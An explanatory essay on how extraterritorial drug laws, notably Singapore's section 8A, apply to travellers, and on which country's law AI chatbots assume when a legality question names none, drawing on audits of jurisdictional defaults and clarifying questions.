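# Travelers, nationality and extraterritorial law in AI answers about legality

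## When is a question about legality governed by the law of another place?

Extraterritorial law is law that a state applies to acts done outside its territory. Most law applies only within a state's borders, where visitors have to obey it like everyone else. But some states also punish their citizens, and sometimes their residents, for things they do abroad, and states generally control what people carry across their borders. In *Extraterritoriality*, an encyclopedia entry on international law, Kamminga (2020) defines the wider concept as a state's competence to make, apply and enforce rules for persons, property or events beyond its territory.

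A traveler's act can therefore fall under several countries' laws at once. A law governs the act if the traveler could face punishment under it or if officials could use it to stop her. People now ask AI systems about such acts, often in a few words that don't name a country.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a woman who is a permanent resident of Singapore, but not a citizen, works in London and has booked a holiday in Vancouver. Before she leaves, she asks an AI, "Is cannabis legal?"

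Cannabis is illegal in London, where she is asking. The British government's guidance page *Drugs penalties* lists it as a Class B drug, with a maximum penalty for possession of five years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. The usual outcome may be much milder, since police can give a warning or an on-the-spot fine of up to £90. These rules apply to her while she is in Britain, but they are almost entirely irrelevant to her holiday.

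In Vancouver the answer is yes, within limits. According to the Government of British Columbia's *Possession and purchasing limits*, as updated in May 2026, anyone aged 19 or older may carry up to 30 grams of dried cannabis in public and buy the same amount in one transaction. The rule is the same for tourists and locals. Even "Canada" is slightly too broad a place to ask about, because the legal age and the places where people may buy or smoke cannabis differ between provinces, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Travelling with cannabis*.

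A Singaporean who smokes cannabis in Vancouver can obey every Canadian rule and still commit an offence under Singaporean law. Section 8A of the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1973*, in the text on Singapore Statutes Online, extends the offence of consuming a controlled drug to citizens and permanent residents who do it abroad. The Central Narcotics Bureau's public summary of the statute, *Misuse of Drugs Act (MDA)*, gives the penalty as one to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$20,000, or both.

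If the traveler flies home to Britain with cannabis still in her bag, she would commit an offence in each country. Section 11 of the Government of Canada's *Cannabis Act* (2018) prohibits anyone from importing or exporting cannabis without authorization, even if the destination permits cannabis. The maximum penalty is 14 years in prison, or six months and a $5,000 fine if prosecutors choose the lesser procedure. In Britain, her offence would be importing a Class B drug.

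### The facts that select a law

Those answers depended on different facts about her, some more important than others: where she is when she asks, where the act will happen, her citizenship or residence, and which borders she crosses.

Her location when she asks is the least informative fact. It determines which law applies only to what she does in London. It seems like a sensible guide only because most people ask about things they mean to do where they are, whereas travelers may be asking about something they will do elsewhere.

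The law of the place where the act happens nearly always matters. The Government of Canada's *Drugs, alcohol and travel outside Canada* tells Canadians that they are fully subject to the law of any country they visit or pass through, and that ignorance of that law is no excuse. Citizenship and residence matter less often, because a state has to choose, law by law, to extend a prohibition abroad. Britain has not done so for simple possession of cannabis, so a British citizen with no tie to Singapore who smokes it on holiday in Canada has only Canadian law to consider. Someone covered by Singapore's ban on using cannabis abroad who smokes it in London breaks both British and Singaporean law.

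As a permanent resident of Singapore, she is not a Singaporean citizen, so unless she is stateless, she is a citizen of another country, which she has not mentioned. That country may have an extraterritorial law of its own.

Travelers easily overlook the laws of countries they only pass through. A transit country may apply its possession and import laws during the stop. Even a domestic flight can divert to another country, where a passenger with 30 grams of cannabis, a lawful amount at home, may face severe penalties, according to the Government of British Columbia. The Government of Canada warns that some countries run random drug tests and can prosecute a person for a drug in the body, even one consumed lawfully in Canada before departure. The person's citizenship doesn't matter, because the offense is having the drug in the body while in that country.

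### The grounds on which states claim jurisdiction

International lawyers sort claims of jurisdiction, or legal authority over a person or an event, by the link between the state and the act.

| Ground | The link | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Territory | The act happens on the state's soil | London police fine a Canadian tourist for the cannabis in his pocket |
| Nationality | The person who acts is a citizen | Singapore prosecutes a citizen who smoked cannabis in Vancouver |
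| Residence | The person who acts has a lasting home in the state | Singapore prosecutes a permanent resident with a foreign passport for the same thing |
| Nationality of the victim | The person harmed is a citizen | Turkey prosecutes a foreigner who injured a Turk abroad |
| Protection of the state | The act threatens the state itself | A state prosecutes a foreigner who forged its banknotes abroad |
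| Universality | None, beyond the gravity of the crime | Any state tries a pirate whom its navy catches |

Territory and nationality, the first two grounds in the table, are the firmest. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8*, a set of study notes on jurisdiction, treats them as settled and the last three as contested. The notes do not list residence as a separate ground, and states that use it tend to add it to a law about citizens, as Singapore did. Nationality jurisdiction in the broad sense, a state's power to make law for its people wherever they are, then covers both citizens and residents.

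In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Rationale of Applying Extra-Territorial Reach* (2023), Singapore's Minister for Home Affairs explained why section 8A covers permanent residents but not holders of work or student passes. The law is aimed at people who live in Singapore permanently and go abroad to avoid its drug laws, because Singapore has to deal with any addiction they develop. Pass holders stay for a shorter time, and Singapore can revoke their passes and deport them if it finds them abusing drugs. If the woman in the example had held a work pass, section 8A would not have applied to her, but she might still have lost her right to live in Singapore.

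If an act begins in one country and does harm in another, both countries can treat it as having happened on their territory. The best-known judgment on jurisdiction dealt with this question.

### The *Lotus* case

On 2 August 1926 the French steamship *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish steamship, the *Boz-Kourt*, which sank, killing eight people. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, for manslaughter. France objected, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

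France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction, and Turkey argued that it could go ahead unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the court sided with Turkey in a judgment that WorldCourts reproduces. Lawyers have quoted two of its statements ever since. The first is that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a specific rule permits it. The second is that international law leaves a state wide discretion to try people on its own territory for acts done abroad. The court added that all or nearly all legal systems already punished some offences committed elsewhere.

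The court relied on the fact that the deaths occurred aboard a Turkish ship, which it treated as equivalent to Turkish territory. It expressly declined to decide whether the victims' nationality would have been enough by itself.

Serdy (2026), in a centenary essay defending the *Lotus* judgment, concedes that it meets near-universal disapproval. Treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982 reversed the outcome for collisions at sea, so that only the state whose flag the accused's ship flies, or the accused's own state of nationality, may now prosecute. Textbooks have also reversed the general rule, so that states have jurisdiction over their territory and, in a limited number of situations, over events outside it. *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, goes further, arguing that state practice has moved away from *Lotus*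 and now requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. The post cites section 407 of the Restatement (Fourth), an influential American summary of foreign relations law.

The dispute matters less for travelers than its intensity suggests, because a person's state of citizenship can satisfy either test, and a lasting right of residence is probably a genuine connection too. The disagreement would matter if a state punished someone with no connection to it for an act committed abroad against another person with no connection to it.

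Both camps accept that jurisdictions can overlap. Serdy stresses that jurisdiction is rarely exclusive and gives a recent case roughly like *Lotus*, in which an arbitral tribunal found in 2020 that India and Italy both had jurisdiction over the shooting of two Indian fishermen by Italian guards on a merchant ship. The everyday question "which country's law applies?" is therefore misleading, because it implies a single answer. Parties to a cross-border sales contract can choose one law in advance, but nobody can do that for criminal law, and each state's courts apply their own. A Singaporean judge would not acquit the woman on the ground that her purchase was legal in British Columbia.

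### Why the law often waits for the traveler to come home

The two statements in *Lotus* separate the power to make law from the power to enforce it. Limits on the power to make law have loosened and tightened over the century. Limits on enforcement jurisdiction, the power to arrest, test, try or punish, have hardly changed. Opinio Juris describes this jurisdiction as still strictly territorial, a rule recorded in section 432 of the Restatement.

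In the example, Singapore's legislature may forbid the woman to smoke in Vancouver, but its officers may not stop her or take a urine sample there. They may do both at the airport in Singapore. Section 8A fits this limit closely because it applies where a urine test under the Singaporean statute shows that the person has consumed a drug, so officers can obtain evidence in Singapore of an offence committed in Canada.

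The same design is at least a century old. Article 6 of the Turkish Penal Code of 1926, which the *Lotus* judgment quotes, covered foreigners who committed offences abroad against Turkey or a Turkish subject, but it applied only if Turkey arrested the offender on its own territory. The offence also had to carry at least a year in prison under Turkish law, the prosecution needed a request from the justice minister or a complaint from the injured party, and the court had to reduce the penalty by a third. States that apply their laws worldwide often leave themselves ways not to enforce them.

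So an extraterritorial law can go unenforced for years, until the person reaches passport control. A permanent resident who never goes back to Singapore is in the same legal position as one who flies there straight from Vancouver, but their risks are very different. "Singapore cannot touch you in Canada" is accurate but incomplete, and it is a bad answer for anyone planning to travel to Singapore.

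A state that does not want to wait can ask another state for help, usually by requesting extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect. The request must then meet a further condition.

### Dual criminality

Dual criminality is the requirement that an act be a crime both where the person did it and in the state that prosecutes or extradites. Courts generally compare the conduct, so the two offences need not have the same name. The requirement can apply to prosecution and to extradition, and these two uses are easy to confuse.

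Extradition is one such case. If Singapore asked Canada to extradite the woman for smoking cannabis in Vancouver, dual criminality would normally defeat the request, because an adult who smokes lawfully bought cannabis there commits no crime. The outcome of a request to Britain would be harder to predict, because Britain punishes possession. Under some extradition laws, it then matters whether the state holding the suspect would itself punish such conduct abroad.

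Local law can also matter because the extraterritorial law itself refers to it. A legislature can provide that its citizens commit an offence abroad only if the local law also forbids the act. If the statute includes that condition, "it is legal there" is a defence at home. Section 8A does not include it, so whether the act is legal locally is irrelevant under that section.

There is a fair argument for applying an extraterritorial law only when the act is also a crime where it took place, a condition called dual criminality. People can reasonably look to the law of the place they are in, and a foreign state's decision to permit something deserves some respect. But the condition can defeat the law's purpose. Singapore wrote section 8A to catch residents who go abroad to do what Singapore forbids, and a dual criminality requirement would exempt those who choose a destination where the drug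 is legal. Legislatures settle this differently for different crimes, so a traveler can infer little about one extraterritorial law from an answer about another.

### Two passports, and what a consulate can do

A person with dual nationality may be subject to the laws of both her countries while abroad. Under the 1930 Hague Convention on conflicts of nationality laws, each state may regard her as its own national, whichever passport she travelled on. She may therefore face prosecution in one of her countries for something that is lawful where she did it and lawful for citizens of the other.

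Dual nationality also weakens the help she can expect. The same convention bars a state from giving diplomatic protection to one of its nationals against another state of which she is also a national. If a dual citizen is arrested in her second country, officials there may treat her only as their own citizen and restrict her access to the first country's consul.

Consular help is limited even in the simple case. Canadian officials can contact a detained citizen's family, provide a list of local lawyers and press for fair treatment under local law. According to the Government of Canada, officials cannot get anyone out of prison, intervene in a case, ask for special treatment or pay for a lawyer. The local authorities do not have to tell the consulate about an arrest unless the detainee asks them to. Consulates normally serve citizens, so the woman in the example would need to call the consulate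 of the country on her passport. Singapore would probably have no duty to help her in Vancouver, although its drug law still applied to her there.

### What reaches an AI system

An AI model asked "is cannabis legal?" receives the question and sometimes a rough location, which the product may take from the user's internet connection or settings. It seldom has her citizenship or residence status, and it has her itinerary only if she has mentioned it in the conversation. Here the location would be London. A model that relied on it would describe British law correctly, but of the four facts that select a law, location is the least relevant to her holiday.

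## Which country's law do AI systems assume when the user does not say?

When a user asks whether something is legal without naming a country, an AI system can apply one country's law, compare several countries' laws, answer in general terms or ask which country the user means. The country whose law it applies is its jurisdictional default, which depends on the model's training and on any other information the product sends with the question.

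### What reaches the model besides the question

The model always receives the user's message, which may name a destination or hint at a country through its language, spelling or currency. What else the model receives depends on the product and its settings.

According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate a user's country, state or city from her IP address. Sharing a more precise location from her phone or computer is optional and off by default. When ChatGPT rewrites her question into search queries, it may add her approximate location or details from saved memories, which are notes kept from earlier chats. If she has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants can become a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. OpenAI's examples concern restaurants, news and weather, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT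 would treat "is cannabis legal?" the same way.

Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?* describes a similar arrangement for the company's consumer chatbot, Claude. Features such as web search may use a city or region inferred from the IP address, and users can turn this off. On a company account, according to Anthropic, an administrator can also turn it off, so the same person may get a location-aware answer at home but not at work. Anthropic also infers each user's country to enforce its terms, prevent abuse and show the features available there. Nobody can turn that off, but none of those purposes requires the model to see the country. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists the time zone among the data the company receives, but that doesn't show that Claude receives it.

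Google (2026) lists more sources of location for its Gemini apps: the device, the IP address, and the home or work addresses in the user's Google Account. Google says its search services may also tailor AI responses to an area the user has searched from before. DuckDuckGo states most clearly that it passes location to the model's provider. Its Duck.ai service, which gives people access to other companies' models, shares the user's nearest city with those companies, but only if the user turns the setting on.

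The company that deploys a model can also set the default in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) prints one such prompt, written in German for questions from law courses. It tells the model to rely on Swiss law unless the question explicitly calls for something else. It also forbids disclaimers and suggestions that the user do her own research, which would rule out some of the warnings a traveler needs.

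Neither the OpenAI nor the Anthropic help page mentions citizenship or residence status, so a model probably has this information only if the user has stated it, in the current chat or in a saved memory.

### How each signal misleads

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's internet traffic through another server, often in another country. OpenAI warns that this can change the location ChatGPT infers. The other signals can also be wrong, for more ordinary reasons.

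| Signal | Example | Law it suggests | Law the person needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | A Chinese speaker living in Toronto asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance | China | Canada |
| IP address | The Singaporean permanent resident in London asks about cannabis before her trip to Vancouver | Britain | Canada and Singapore |
| IP address behind a VPN | A man in Tokyo connects through a server in Amsterdam and asks about cannabis | Netherlands | Japan |
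| Saved memory | A student who once mentioned living in Texas has moved to Berlin and asks about carrying a knife | Texas | Germany |
| Home address in an account | An engineer from Leeds now lives in Dubai and never updated the address | Britain | United Arab Emirates |
| System prompt | A French tourist in Rome uses a Swiss company's legal assistant | Switzerland | Italy |

Old information can be more useful than new information, though, because extraterritorial laws depend on ties that people keep when they move. For the woman in London, a saved memory that she is a permanent resident of Singapore would matter more than her current location, because it is the only clue that Singapore's drug law covers her. A product that replaced her old home with her new one would lose that clue.

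### An audit in two languages

The most direct evidence on which country's law AI systems assume concerns the language of the question. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven models 60 questions that named no country, in both English and Chinese. The questions were short phrases, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Tax filing and payment procedures". They took topics from legal datasets and international governance frameworks, then removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies.

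Four of the models came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered every question under three conditions: with no system prompt from the researchers, with a prompt asking for a helpful, direct and concise answer, and with a prompt that included the instruction "Give only one answer". This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who did not know which model wrote which answer, labeled each answer by the country whose laws and institutions it mainly relied on.

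The percentages below pool the seven models, by arithmetic from the shares that Wang and Suresh give separately for American and Chinese models.

| System prompt | Language | US | China | Another single jurisdiction | Several countries | Generic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| None | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Helpful and concise | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
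| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| One answer only | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

When told to give one answer, the models used a US framework for 74.5% of English questions and a Chinese framework for 53.3% of Chinese questions. Without that instruction, the US share in English was about a quarter, and most English answers either compared countries or stayed general. For Chinese questions, the share of answers using a Chinese framework was about half regardless of the instruction. Ordinary chatbots probably behave more like the models that were not told to give one answer. However, developers sometimes also push models toward a single answer, as the Swiss prompt does by banning disclaimers.

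The language of the question explains which country's law a model assumes much better than the developer's nationality does. When told to give one answer in English, the Chinese models used a US framework 81.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the American models. The American models chose another single jurisdiction, such as Britain, India or the European Union, in 21.2% of cases. All seven models leaned toward Chinese law in Chinese and US law in English, though to different degrees. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used a US framework for 25% of English questions and Gemini 3 Flash for 54%.

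The size of the effect is uncertain because the study covered only seven models and 60 questions. Wang and Suresh repeatedly resampled both to see how much the gaps between languages varied. With no system prompt, American models used a Chinese framework 42.5 percentage points more often in Chinese than in English (95% interval 17.1 to 65.0). The smallest gap was in Chinese models' use of US frameworks, which was 15 points higher in English (95% interval 5.6 to 24.4). None of the intervals included zero, so I trust the direction of the gaps much more than their size.

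The labels look reliable enough for differences this large. A second bilingual coder labeled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 125 (83.3%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two coders always agree, was 0.78. It was 0.72 for the simpler question of whether an answer relied on one specific jurisdiction.

The labels don't distinguish an answer that opens with "In the United States" from one that cites American agencies but never says that its rules are American. The first contains a scope statement, a sentence saying which country the answer covers, so a reader in Toronto would know to look elsewhere. The US and Chinese shares are therefore upper limits on how often models assumed those countries' laws without saying so. There is also no separate label for asking the user which country she means.

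### Why the language of the question might matter

Wang and Suresh do not claim to have isolated the effect of language. Their experiment cannot separate the effects of training data, human feedback in later training, translation wording, and any hidden localization by a company. They suggest that English text about taxes or labor unions often refers to American institutions, while Chinese text on these subjects mostly refers to those in mainland China. Feedback from raters in the United States could reinforce the American default. These explanations are plausible, but the audit does not test them.

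The Chinese questions may have contained more evidence about their country than the English versions, even after the researchers removed the obvious cues. They are written in simplified characters, the standard script in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One also uses the term for administrative reconsideration, a formal procedure in mainland law.

The Chinese default can be defended too. Most people who write in simplified Chinese live in mainland China, whereas English speakers are spread over many countries, so guessing the country from the language will be right more often in Chinese. But the guess fails for emigrants, students abroad and travelers, the people most likely to need another country's law. It can also fail for people in Singapore, which uses simplified characters too. If the woman in London had asked in Chinese, a mainland default would have given her Chinese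 law, although her trip did not involve China and that law would have mattered to her only if she were a Chinese citizen.

### What the audit leaves untested

The 60 questions concern public administration. A few touch on criminal procedure, such as legal aid and protections during investigations, but none asks whether a person may use a drug, carry a weapon or bring a medicine through an airport. The audit therefore does not show whether models are more cautious about such questions or have stronger defaults because so much has been written about American drug and gun laws.

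The experiment also varied only the language and the system prompt. It did not specify a user's nationality, destination or layover. The questions were bare phrases without surrounding conversation, and the researchers ran the models themselves or used APIs, without a consumer account's saved memories. A chatbot on a phone may have access to the user's location, which could make its default better for residents and worse for travelers.

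### Defaults in real English questions

Real questions contain more clues than bare phrases, so they might lead to fewer wrong assumptions. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,077 English-language questions that people have put to chatbots, on subjects including health, money, morals and law. A model judged whether each answer fell back on American rules or institutions when the question gave no sign of a country. An answer passed if it clearly said that its information was American or told the user to check local rules. This test comes closer to measuring silent defaults than Wang and Suresh's labels do.

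One user asked whether government agencies hire appraisal trainees. The AI system answered yes and listed only U.S. agencies: the Internal Revenue Service, the Army Corps of Engineers and state transportation departments.

Failure rates were much lower than in the two-language audit. On factual questions without web search, 4.9% of GPT-5.4's answers failed, against 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This is partly because many of the questions do not depend on a country, and only 247 of the 3,077 were about law. The failure rate on questions where the country matters must be higher, but Ceron and colleagues do not report it separately.

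Web search did not reliably reduce failures. On the same factual questions, it lowered Gemini's failure rate to 9.1%, but GPT-5.4's rose to 8.0% and Claude's to 21.0%. The researchers tested only whether search reduced failures, so they did not test the two increases. One possible reason for the increases is that English-language searches return many American pages.

These figures need a wide margin of error because people struggle to agree on what counts as an American default. Two annotators applying the rubric reached a kappa of 0.28, which rose to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. On most of the other criteria, they reached 0.80 or more after discussion.

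### Nobody seems to have varied the passport

No published audit appears to have held a legal question fixed while changing the asker's citizenship, residence status or destination. Several studies come close, but in each the researchers supplied much of the information that a traveler leaves out. *Place Matters* (2025) gave models legal scenarios that stated the place as Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and compared how often the models made up or misdescribed laws. *CrossLex* (2026) counts confusion between jurisdictions as a type of error, but its questions belong to jurisdictions that the researchers chose in advance, including China and California. The lawyer prompt in *DLawBench* (2026), a test based on simulated consultations, tells the model which country's legal system to apply.

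*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls for audits that swap the jurisdiction and for labels that record whether a model answered, narrowed its answer, asked a question, warned or abstained. Researchers could test nationality the same way. They could ask about cannabis in Vancouver on behalf of a Briton, a Singaporean citizen and a holder of a Singaporean work pass, and check whether the answer changes only for the Singaporean citizen.

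### Do models ask?

A model that doesn't know which country the user means could ask, but models seldom ask for missing information of any kind, according to *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed information from 250 complete requests by users of a commercial assistant and counted how often seven models replied with a question. On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. The other four, all open models, each asked less than 4% of the time.

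Telling a model to ask questions helps, but the model then also asks when nothing is missing. With a system prompt that encouraged questions, Qwen3.5-27B, one of the open models, asked on 47.2% of the vaguest requests, up from 2.0%, and on 42.8% of requests that were already complete, up from 1.6%. Training worked much better. After Zhang and colleagues rewarded the model for questions that recovered missing information, it asked on 91.2% of the vaguest requests and only 5.2% of the complete ones. The requests weren't specifically legal, and the simulated user always cooperated, so a real traveler might be harder to help. But developers could probably get models to ask more often when information is missing.

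Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, reach a similar conclusion with ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous, sometimes because the question left out a region. (The start date of a television series may differ between Britain and the United States, for example.) When told to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The 60–80% figure somewhat overstates the models' ability to recognize ambiguity, since many of them also called clear questions ambiguous.

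The models produced clarifying questions even less often when they were given relevant passages. This may be relevant to the disappointing results for web search, because a page that answers the question for one country can seem to answer it for everyone.

A model can also ask for the wrong fact. If it asked the woman in London which country she was in, she would say Britain and get an answer based on British law. She might trust that answer more because the model had asked. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, found that they can make users feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still has problems.

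## Can a person be punished at home for using drugs where they are legal?

A person can be punished at home if the legislature there has extended its drug law to acts abroad. Singapore punishes citizens and permanent residents for using drugs anywhere in the world under section 8A of its Misuse of Drugs Act, which covered the woman on holiday in Vancouver. South Korea can also punish its nationals for drug use abroad, under a general rule that applies its criminal law to them wherever they are. Japan applies some of its drug offences abroad, but it is less clear that using a drug is one of them.

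Section 8A is unusual even in Singapore. In a case about a theft on the high seas, three judges noted that the country's criminal law generally does not cover acts outside its territory (Mothership, 2023). An AI system that applied only this general rule would wrongly tell a Singaporean that smoking cannabis in Canada is not a crime under Singapore law.

### What section 8A extends

Section 8 of Singapore's *Misuse of Drugs Act* (1973) makes possessing a controlled drug and consuming one separate offences. Section 8A extends only the consumption offence to acts abroad. In the version in force in April 2018, reproduced on Singapore Statutes Online, it applies to citizens and permanent residents whose urine tests show that they consumed a controlled drug. The authorities may then treat the offence as if it had happened in Singapore. There is no exception for places where the drug is legal.

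Singapore's Parliament has since amended the Act but seems to have kept this design. The *Misuse of Drugs (Amendment) Bill* (2023) repeats the formula almost word for word in a new section, 11J, which covers psychoactive substances not listed as controlled drugs.

According to the current text on Singapore Statutes Online, the definition of a permanent resident includes anyone who holds a Singapore blue identity card, or an entry or re-entry permit from the Controller of Immigration. It does not mention time spent in the country, so section 8A covers the woman in the example even though she lives and works in London.

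Section 13 may also matter before the traveler leaves. The 2018 version makes it an offence to do something "preparatory to, or in furtherance of," an act abroad that would break the statute if it took place in Singapore. On that wording, a work pass holder in Singapore who orders cannabis for delivery to his hotel in Vancouver could be at risk, although section 8A does not cover him. Another paragraph of section 13 covers helping someone commit a drug offence abroad, but only if the act is also an offence under the drug law of that place. The statute therefore requires a form of dual criminality for helpers, but not for citizens and permanent residents who use drugs themselves.

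### From a urine sample to a charge

Singaporean officers cannot test anyone in Vancouver, so they gather the evidence in Singapore. The 2018 version of the statute sets out the procedure:

1. An officer of the Central Narcotics Bureau, an immigration officer or a police officer of at least sergeant's rank may demand a urine sample from anyone whom the officer reasonably suspects of consuming drugs. Failing to provide one without a reasonable excuse is a separate offence.
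2. Officials divide the sample into three parts and run a preliminary test on the first.
3. Two different people, normally government analysts, each test one of the remaining parts.
4. If both find a controlled drug, section 22 presumes that the person consumed it unlawfully, unless he proves otherwise.

A foreign visitor could try to rebut that presumption by proving that he took the drug in Canada. This would be no defence for a citizen or permanent resident, because section 8A also makes it an offence for them to consume the drug in Canada.

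An immigration officer can turn away a foreigner who refuses the test or whose sample is positive, and a preliminary test is enough for that decision.

Officers may also demand hair samples, but section 8A, the presumption in section 22 and the new section 11J mention only urine tests. A hair test can help an investigation, but on this wording it does not by itself bring drug use abroad under section 8A.

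Travelers can also be tested after they leave the airport. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Misuse of Drugs (Amendment) Act 2023* (2023), the Bureau's director can recall any former drug abuser for a urine test at any time in their life.

Prosecutors use section 8A. The court record *DAC 916068—2014 & 8 Ors, Magistrate’s Appeal No 9168/2016/01-02* includes a charge against a Singaporean citizen for consuming methamphetamine outside Singapore. He also faced two charges for consuming other drugs abroad and one for importing fifty tablets. Importing drugs is much more serious than using them, and the ban on it applies to people of every nationality.

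### The penalties depend on the substance

| Substance | Use abroad an offence since | First offence | Repeat offence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled drugs such as cannabis | 1998 | 1 to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to S$20,000, or both | At least 3 years in prison (2018 version) |
| Other psychoactive substances | June 2024 | Up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to S$20,000, or both | 3 to 10 years in prison |
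| Etomidate | September 2025 | A fine of S$700 (S$500 for those under 18) and up to six months of rehabilitation | Six months of supervision, and a longer regime from the third time |

The one-year minimum in the first row applies only if the court chooses prison rather than a fine. In some cases, according to the Central Narcotics Bureau, its director can instead commit a drug abuser to a rehabilitation centre. An AI answer that gives only the ten-year maximum would be technically correct but rather misleading.

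The second row covers a very broad range of substances. The 2023 amendments define a psychoactive substance as anything that can stimulate or depress the central nervous system and so affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state, except substances on an official exclusion list. The traveler has to prove that a substance is on the exclusion list. So a new synthetic drug's absence from Singapore's list of controlled drugs no longer means that a citizen may take it abroad.

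### Etomidate and drug-laced vapes

Dealers in Southeast Asia have put etomidate, an anaesthetic, into vapes that Singaporeans call Kpods. Singapore listed etomidate as a Class C controlled drug on 1 September 2025. Three weeks later, a minister confirmed in Parliament that the rule on use abroad applies to it (Sun and Wong, 2025, *S’poreans, PRs who vape Kpods overseas will be dealt with*).

The penalties increase gradually with repeat offences. A second offence brings six months of mandatory supervision with drug testing and rehabilitation. From the third offence, users aged 16 or over face a 12-month regime that starts in a drug rehabilitation centre, while younger users face 12 months of supervision and testing.

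These rules may not last. The health minister, Ong Ye Kung, told Parliament that the government planned to pass new legislation in the first quarter of 2026. He wanted his ministry to be able to order rehabilitation and supervision for users of a new substance before there are full clinical data on its harms. Anyone who answers a question about etomidate should therefore check what Parliament has done since. An answer based only on a model's training data may well include only the 2025 rules, or none at all.

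### Why Singapore wants the rule

Singapore introduced section 8A in the late 1990s to deter residents from taking drugs abroad to sustain an addiction. Mothership's *Is it okay for Singaporeans to take drugs overseas?* (2018) dates the change to July 1997, but the Ministry of Home Affairs gives 1998, and the statute's notes cite a 1998 amending act.

Derrick Goh, a member of Parliament, asked whether the government would extend the rule to other residents, such as people on Long-Term Visit Passes or Dependant's Passes. In May 2023 the minister replied that pass holders' stays were too short to make this necessary "for now", so the government could still extend the rule to them later.

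The reasoning works well for a resident who flies to Bangkok every month to use heroin and comes home addicted, but poorly for the woman in London, whom the section covers even though she may never live in Singapore again. The section doesn't cover a foreigner who has lived in Singapore for ten years on renewed passes. If he becomes addicted, Singapore may face the same problems as with a permanent resident, at least until it deports him. Singapore probably chose citizenship and permanent residence more because they are easy to check at a border than because they closely match the people who cause the problem.

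### The Schooling case

Many Singaporeans learned about the rule in 2022 through Joseph Schooling, who had won the country's first Olympic gold medal in 2016. Schooling admitted that he had consumed cannabis in May 2022, while on short leave from full-time national service to train and compete at the Southeast Asian Games in Hanoi. The South China Morning Post's *Singapore’s Schooling saga of cannabis use abroad raises questions over long arm* reported that he had earlier tested negative for drugs. He apologised publicly and was reprimanded but not jailed.

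The case is often discussed alongside section 8A but is a poor example of it, because the section depends on a positive urine test and an admission alone does not seem to satisfy it. But Schooling was a serviceman, so the authorities had other options under military law. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, servicemen caught using drugs can face charges under the Singapore Armed Forces Act. A person's job can therefore make them subject to another law, which their passport and itinerary would not show.

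Official figures on prosecutions for drug use abroad are hard to find, so it is unclear how often ordinary travelers face consequences. According to the South China Morning Post, the Bureau said it carried out more than 100 operations with the police and checkpoint authorities at Singapore's borders in 2021. That is a count of operations, so it is little help in estimating how many travelers gave samples, how many tested positive or how many had taken the drug abroad. An AI system has no good basis for telling a traveler that the risk of a test is high or low.

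### South Korea and Japan

South Korea covers drug use abroad through its general criminal law, without a special section like 8A. Article 3 of its Criminal Act applies the Act to nationals who commit crimes outside the country, and Article 8 extends this rule to offences in other statutes unless they provide otherwise. The narcotics law therefore applies to a South Korean citizen in Vancouver, and Article 3 does not require the act to be a crime there as well.

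The South Korean rule covers a different group of people from Singapore's because it depends on nationality alone. It applies to a South Korean citizen who has lived in Toronto since childhood, but not to a Canadian who has lived in Seoul for twenty years and smokes cannabis on a visit to Toronto, as long as she brings none back. Someone who read only the narcotics statute could miss the rule, because it is in the general part of another law.

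Article 3 of Japan's Penal Code lists serious crimes, such as murder and arson, for which Japan punishes its nationals wherever they commit them. Drug use is not on the list, but Japan's drug statutes name particular offences that apply outside the country.

When Canada legalized cannabis in 2018, Japanese consulates there warned Japanese nationals that Japan's ban on possessing or receiving cannabis, which includes buying it, might apply to them in Canada. The warning did not cover use itself, which was not then a crime even in Japan. Japan criminalized use in December 2024, but a new offence does not automatically apply abroad. A careful answer would tell a Japanese traveler that buying or possessing cannabis in Canada may be punishable in Japan, but would not claim the same about use without checking which offences currently apply abroad.

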